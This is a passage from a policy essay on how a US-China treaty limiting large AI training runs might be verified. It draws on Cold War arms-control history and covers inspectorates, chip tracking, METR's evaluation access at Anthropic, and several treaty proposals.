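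The objection in the post is serious, but it does not make a limit useless. Governments could lower the limit, though each reduction would add smaller sites to check. A cheat could also spread one run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that even clusters of about 5,000 chips could work together, and six of those could complete the 100-day run. They would therefore track the chips themselves from the factory onwards. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas the controlled items used in nuclear programmes each have between six and 59 manufacturers. This concentration would help with tracking future production, but not with chips that have already disappeared into warehouses or with factories whose government wants to conceal their output.

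SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried. An equivalent closed deal for AI might limit the number of very large data centres or the electricity each could use. Satellites could monitor such limits fairly well. But the limits would also restrict ordinary business, since the same data centres serve customers, and developers would keep improving their methods inside the permitted ones, just as both superpowers kept adding warheads to the permitted missiles. A closed deal on data centres is therefore possible but clumsy, while one on training runs looks unachievable, at least with a government that wants to hide a run.

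Better measures of AI models' ability would make the problem of access worse. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Loss follows ability more closely than a count of operations does, but Kaplan warns that it leaves out later training. When European lawmakers drafted their AI Act, the first stage took 90 to 99 per cent of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but later stages now contribute much more. Satellites cannot measure loss, so an inspector would have to test the unfinished model or trust the company to do so.

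### Who could staff an inspectorate

Seismologists in many countries could read the records of the planned test-ban network. Far fewer people know how to run the largest AI training clusters, and Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. An inspectorate would need to recruit from those companies or train people from scratch. Recruits might have to inspect former competitors and might hope to return to their old employers, taking what they had learned with them. The inspectorate would also need to update its methods constantly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

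Few neutral countries are available, and the existing institutions are not neutral from Beijing's point of view. Belfield suggests that an international agency could grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. In 2024 he listed its members as the United States, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI office. Chinese officials would see that group as Gromyko saw the UN majority of 1946, as one that sides with the United States.

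Foreign seismic stations could have exposed a forged test-ban record, but a training run produces no signal that other countries can detect. If an inspector falsely reported that a data centre had passed or failed inspection, no third country could use its own instruments to contradict the report.

Repeating the computation would partly make up for this. Two technicians who don't trust each other can run the same snapshot through the same jointly guarded machine and see that the answer is the same. The old formula of one third American, one third Chinese and one third neutral staff would work well for such a machine, because nobody would have to rely on a colleague's honesty. It would work much less well for interviews and searches for hidden sites, which depend on judgment.

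Experts from the two countries can at least work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and European authors, discusses how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims" and how the two sides could do research both trust. It considers oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification. According to the paper, finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more testing and talks with governments and companies. Independent scholars can agree on a method long before their governments agree to use it, as scientists did at Geneva in 1958.

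### What private evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic's dealings with outside evaluators in 2026 show how an inspectorate might work between parties far less hostile than two rival powers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information, such as details of computing and training, would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would study the private information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

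Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It compared the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up any right to block publication but kept the right to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

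The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described the deleted evidence in general terms and added that much of it could support more than one interpretation.

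METR's position at Anthropic is close to that of the neutral inspector Coe and Vaynman imagined, who sees everything and reports only the conclusion. The experiment suggests that a company will grant such access if it has some control over what information gets out. The drawback is that readers must take METR's word on the points where the evidence matters most. An American reader who knows METR's record may accept that, but a Chinese general has no reason to, since METR is an American organisation that works inside an American company with its permission.

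Deletions would do less harm under the imaginary treaty than they did in METR's report. How much AI speeds up research is a matter of judgment that requires evidence. Whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations is a narrower question, and the two governments could agree in advance on the method and the permitted deletions. Letting a company delay publication would be more dangerous, because a delay of a few weeks might let it finish a forbidden run that inspectors had found in progress.

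### Who would declare a breach

Washington could take four years over the unfamiliar Soviet silos, but a training run can end within weeks. A one-gigawatt campus can power about 700,000 H100s, which could in principle complete 10²⁶ operations in about four days if engineers could use them all together. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a host 108 hours before it must let inspectors in, which would be long enough to finish the run and copy the model.

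Daley concludes that a system which finds a violation only after training is complete "provides information, not a warning". He wants continuous records during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in stages, such as extra inspections first and loss of market access later. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach.

The treaty could go further and separate stopping a run from judging it. If the meters at a site showed unexplained computing above an agreed limit, the operator would have to pause the chips concerned and admit inspectors within a day. No international council would have to vote, and the pause would not amount to a finding of guilt. Each government would then reach its own verdict. Negotiators in the test-ban talks looked for something similar: technical criteria for deciding which tremors were suspicious.

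A false alarm would be expensive for a company serving millions of customers, and a rival might learn how to cause one. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also shut down computers, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That would protect the innocent, but a suspect that is one of those parties could block the shutdown, as any member of Khrushchev's troika could have blocked an inspection. A short automatic pause, ending unless both governments extend it, would at least give inspectors time to look.

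Neither government is likely to give up the final say on whether the other has cheated. An American president could have answered a hidden missile by building another, and he could answer a hidden training run by ordering a similar one, which might let him catch up in weeks or months. If he believed that the violator's new model would give it a lasting advantage before then, he would want to act immediately and would not wait for an international panel to rule. The case for leaving that judgment to national governments is therefore stronger for AI than it was for missiles, provided that a single training run can matter that much.

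Nobody knows whether an AI treaty could tolerate small violations. When both superpowers had thousands of warheads, a few extra ones changed little. Likewise, a model trained with twice the permitted computing might be only slightly better than a legal one, and better training methods could matter more than the extra computing. A run at a hundred times the limit would be more alarming, but it would also take far more chips and be easier to notice. A treaty could therefore leave small excesses to quiet discussion, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear tests slightly over the agreed limit.

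### Four answers to the question of who checks

American writers often start with the United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines for rapid progress and prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. With bilateral checking, two governments can agree on details faster than fifty could, and each receives the evidence directly. American and Soviet officers inspected each other's missiles this way after every scheme for neutral inspectors had failed.

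Third countries would be a bigger problem for bilateral inspection of AI chips than they were for missiles. Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, and American companies build data centres around the world. Inspectors could not enter a site in Malaysia or the Gulf without the host's consent. The INF Treaty dealt with American missiles in Western Europe through separate agreements with the host countries, but these were American allies. Some countries that host AI chips do business with both rivals and might prefer an inspector who works for neither.

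Belfield's international agency would fill this gap. Countries would have to pass its inspections before they could import the most advanced chips, much as countries that accept nuclear safeguards can buy reactors. Audits could be light at first. In one scheme he describes, the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use. A computer sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run.

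The incentive would work well on countries that need foreign chips, but poorly on the United States, whose companies design them. It would also work less well on China as China makes more of its own chips. An agency might therefore end up inspecting every country except the two whose training runs caused the most concern, much as the IAEA did with nuclear programs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments could accept that as a first stage, but it would not hold the United States and China to the limit.

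The most demanding plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards it. Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the limit considered here, and require approval for any above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule leaves a wide margin in case training methods improve.

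Scher and colleagues take the Cold War objections seriously. An executive council, initially with only two members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Inspectors could demand entry to suspicious sites, and each government could also use its own intelligence, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to rely on a neutral verdict. The plan's most intrusive part is its ban on certain kinds of AI research. Researchers can develop ideas with a notebook and a few chips, so coalition authorities would have to rely on interviews and informers. Scher and colleagues concede that verification might leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not exist. Whether accepting these drawbacks is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how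 likely the reader thinks the catastrophe is.

Sceptics can accept that the verification technology would work and still expect no treaty. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". A government that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would lose by agreeing to a limit, however well it could be verified. Coe and Vaynman's model supports the same conclusion, since a weapon that a country can develop quickly requires closer inspection that must also reveal less. The objection is strong while one side expects to win outright, but weaker if the lead keeps changing hands or if both governments come to fear their own systems as much as each other's.

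The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a much smaller arrangement, which it calls AI safety "in parallel". The two governments would share selected warnings and methods for testing dangerous abilities, while each checked its own companies. This raises none of the three Cold War objections, because no outsider would inspect or judge either country. It might prevent some accidents, but neither government could use it to check whether the other was keeping to the 10²⁶ limit.

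### Where American and Chinese interests would differ

A shared inspectorate gives both sides the same information, so it helps the side with weaker intelligence more. For this reason, China argued for international sensors in the test-ban talks. It is less obvious which country has weaker intelligence on AI. Chinese analysts can read American lawsuits, securities filings and newspapers, and American AI employees talk a great deal. American analysts have fewer such sources in China but know more about the international chip trade. The United States might therefore want inspectors who can see inside China's closed system, while China might see little to gain from them.

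Chinese officials would also worry about what a chip count revealed. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and an inspector's record of the type and number in each data centre would show American officials how well the restrictions were working and where smuggled chips had gone. China would have good reason to insist on meters that reported only a total, or on neutral staff who could not pass the details to the American commerce department. Relaxing the restrictions as part of the agreement would remove much of this problem, but the United States would lose a means of pressure.

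Daley expects a government that is falling behind to welcome monitoring that its rival refuses. But an equal limit on computing would affect the two sides differently, because it would reduce the US advantage in chips while leaving American companies free to use any advantage they had in training methods. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to pressure China to get a mutual one. Chinese negotiators might ask for shared methods or a higher limit for the country that is behind. Sharing methods would give away what American companies most want to protect, and a higher limit would be simple to monitor but very hard to get through the US Senate.
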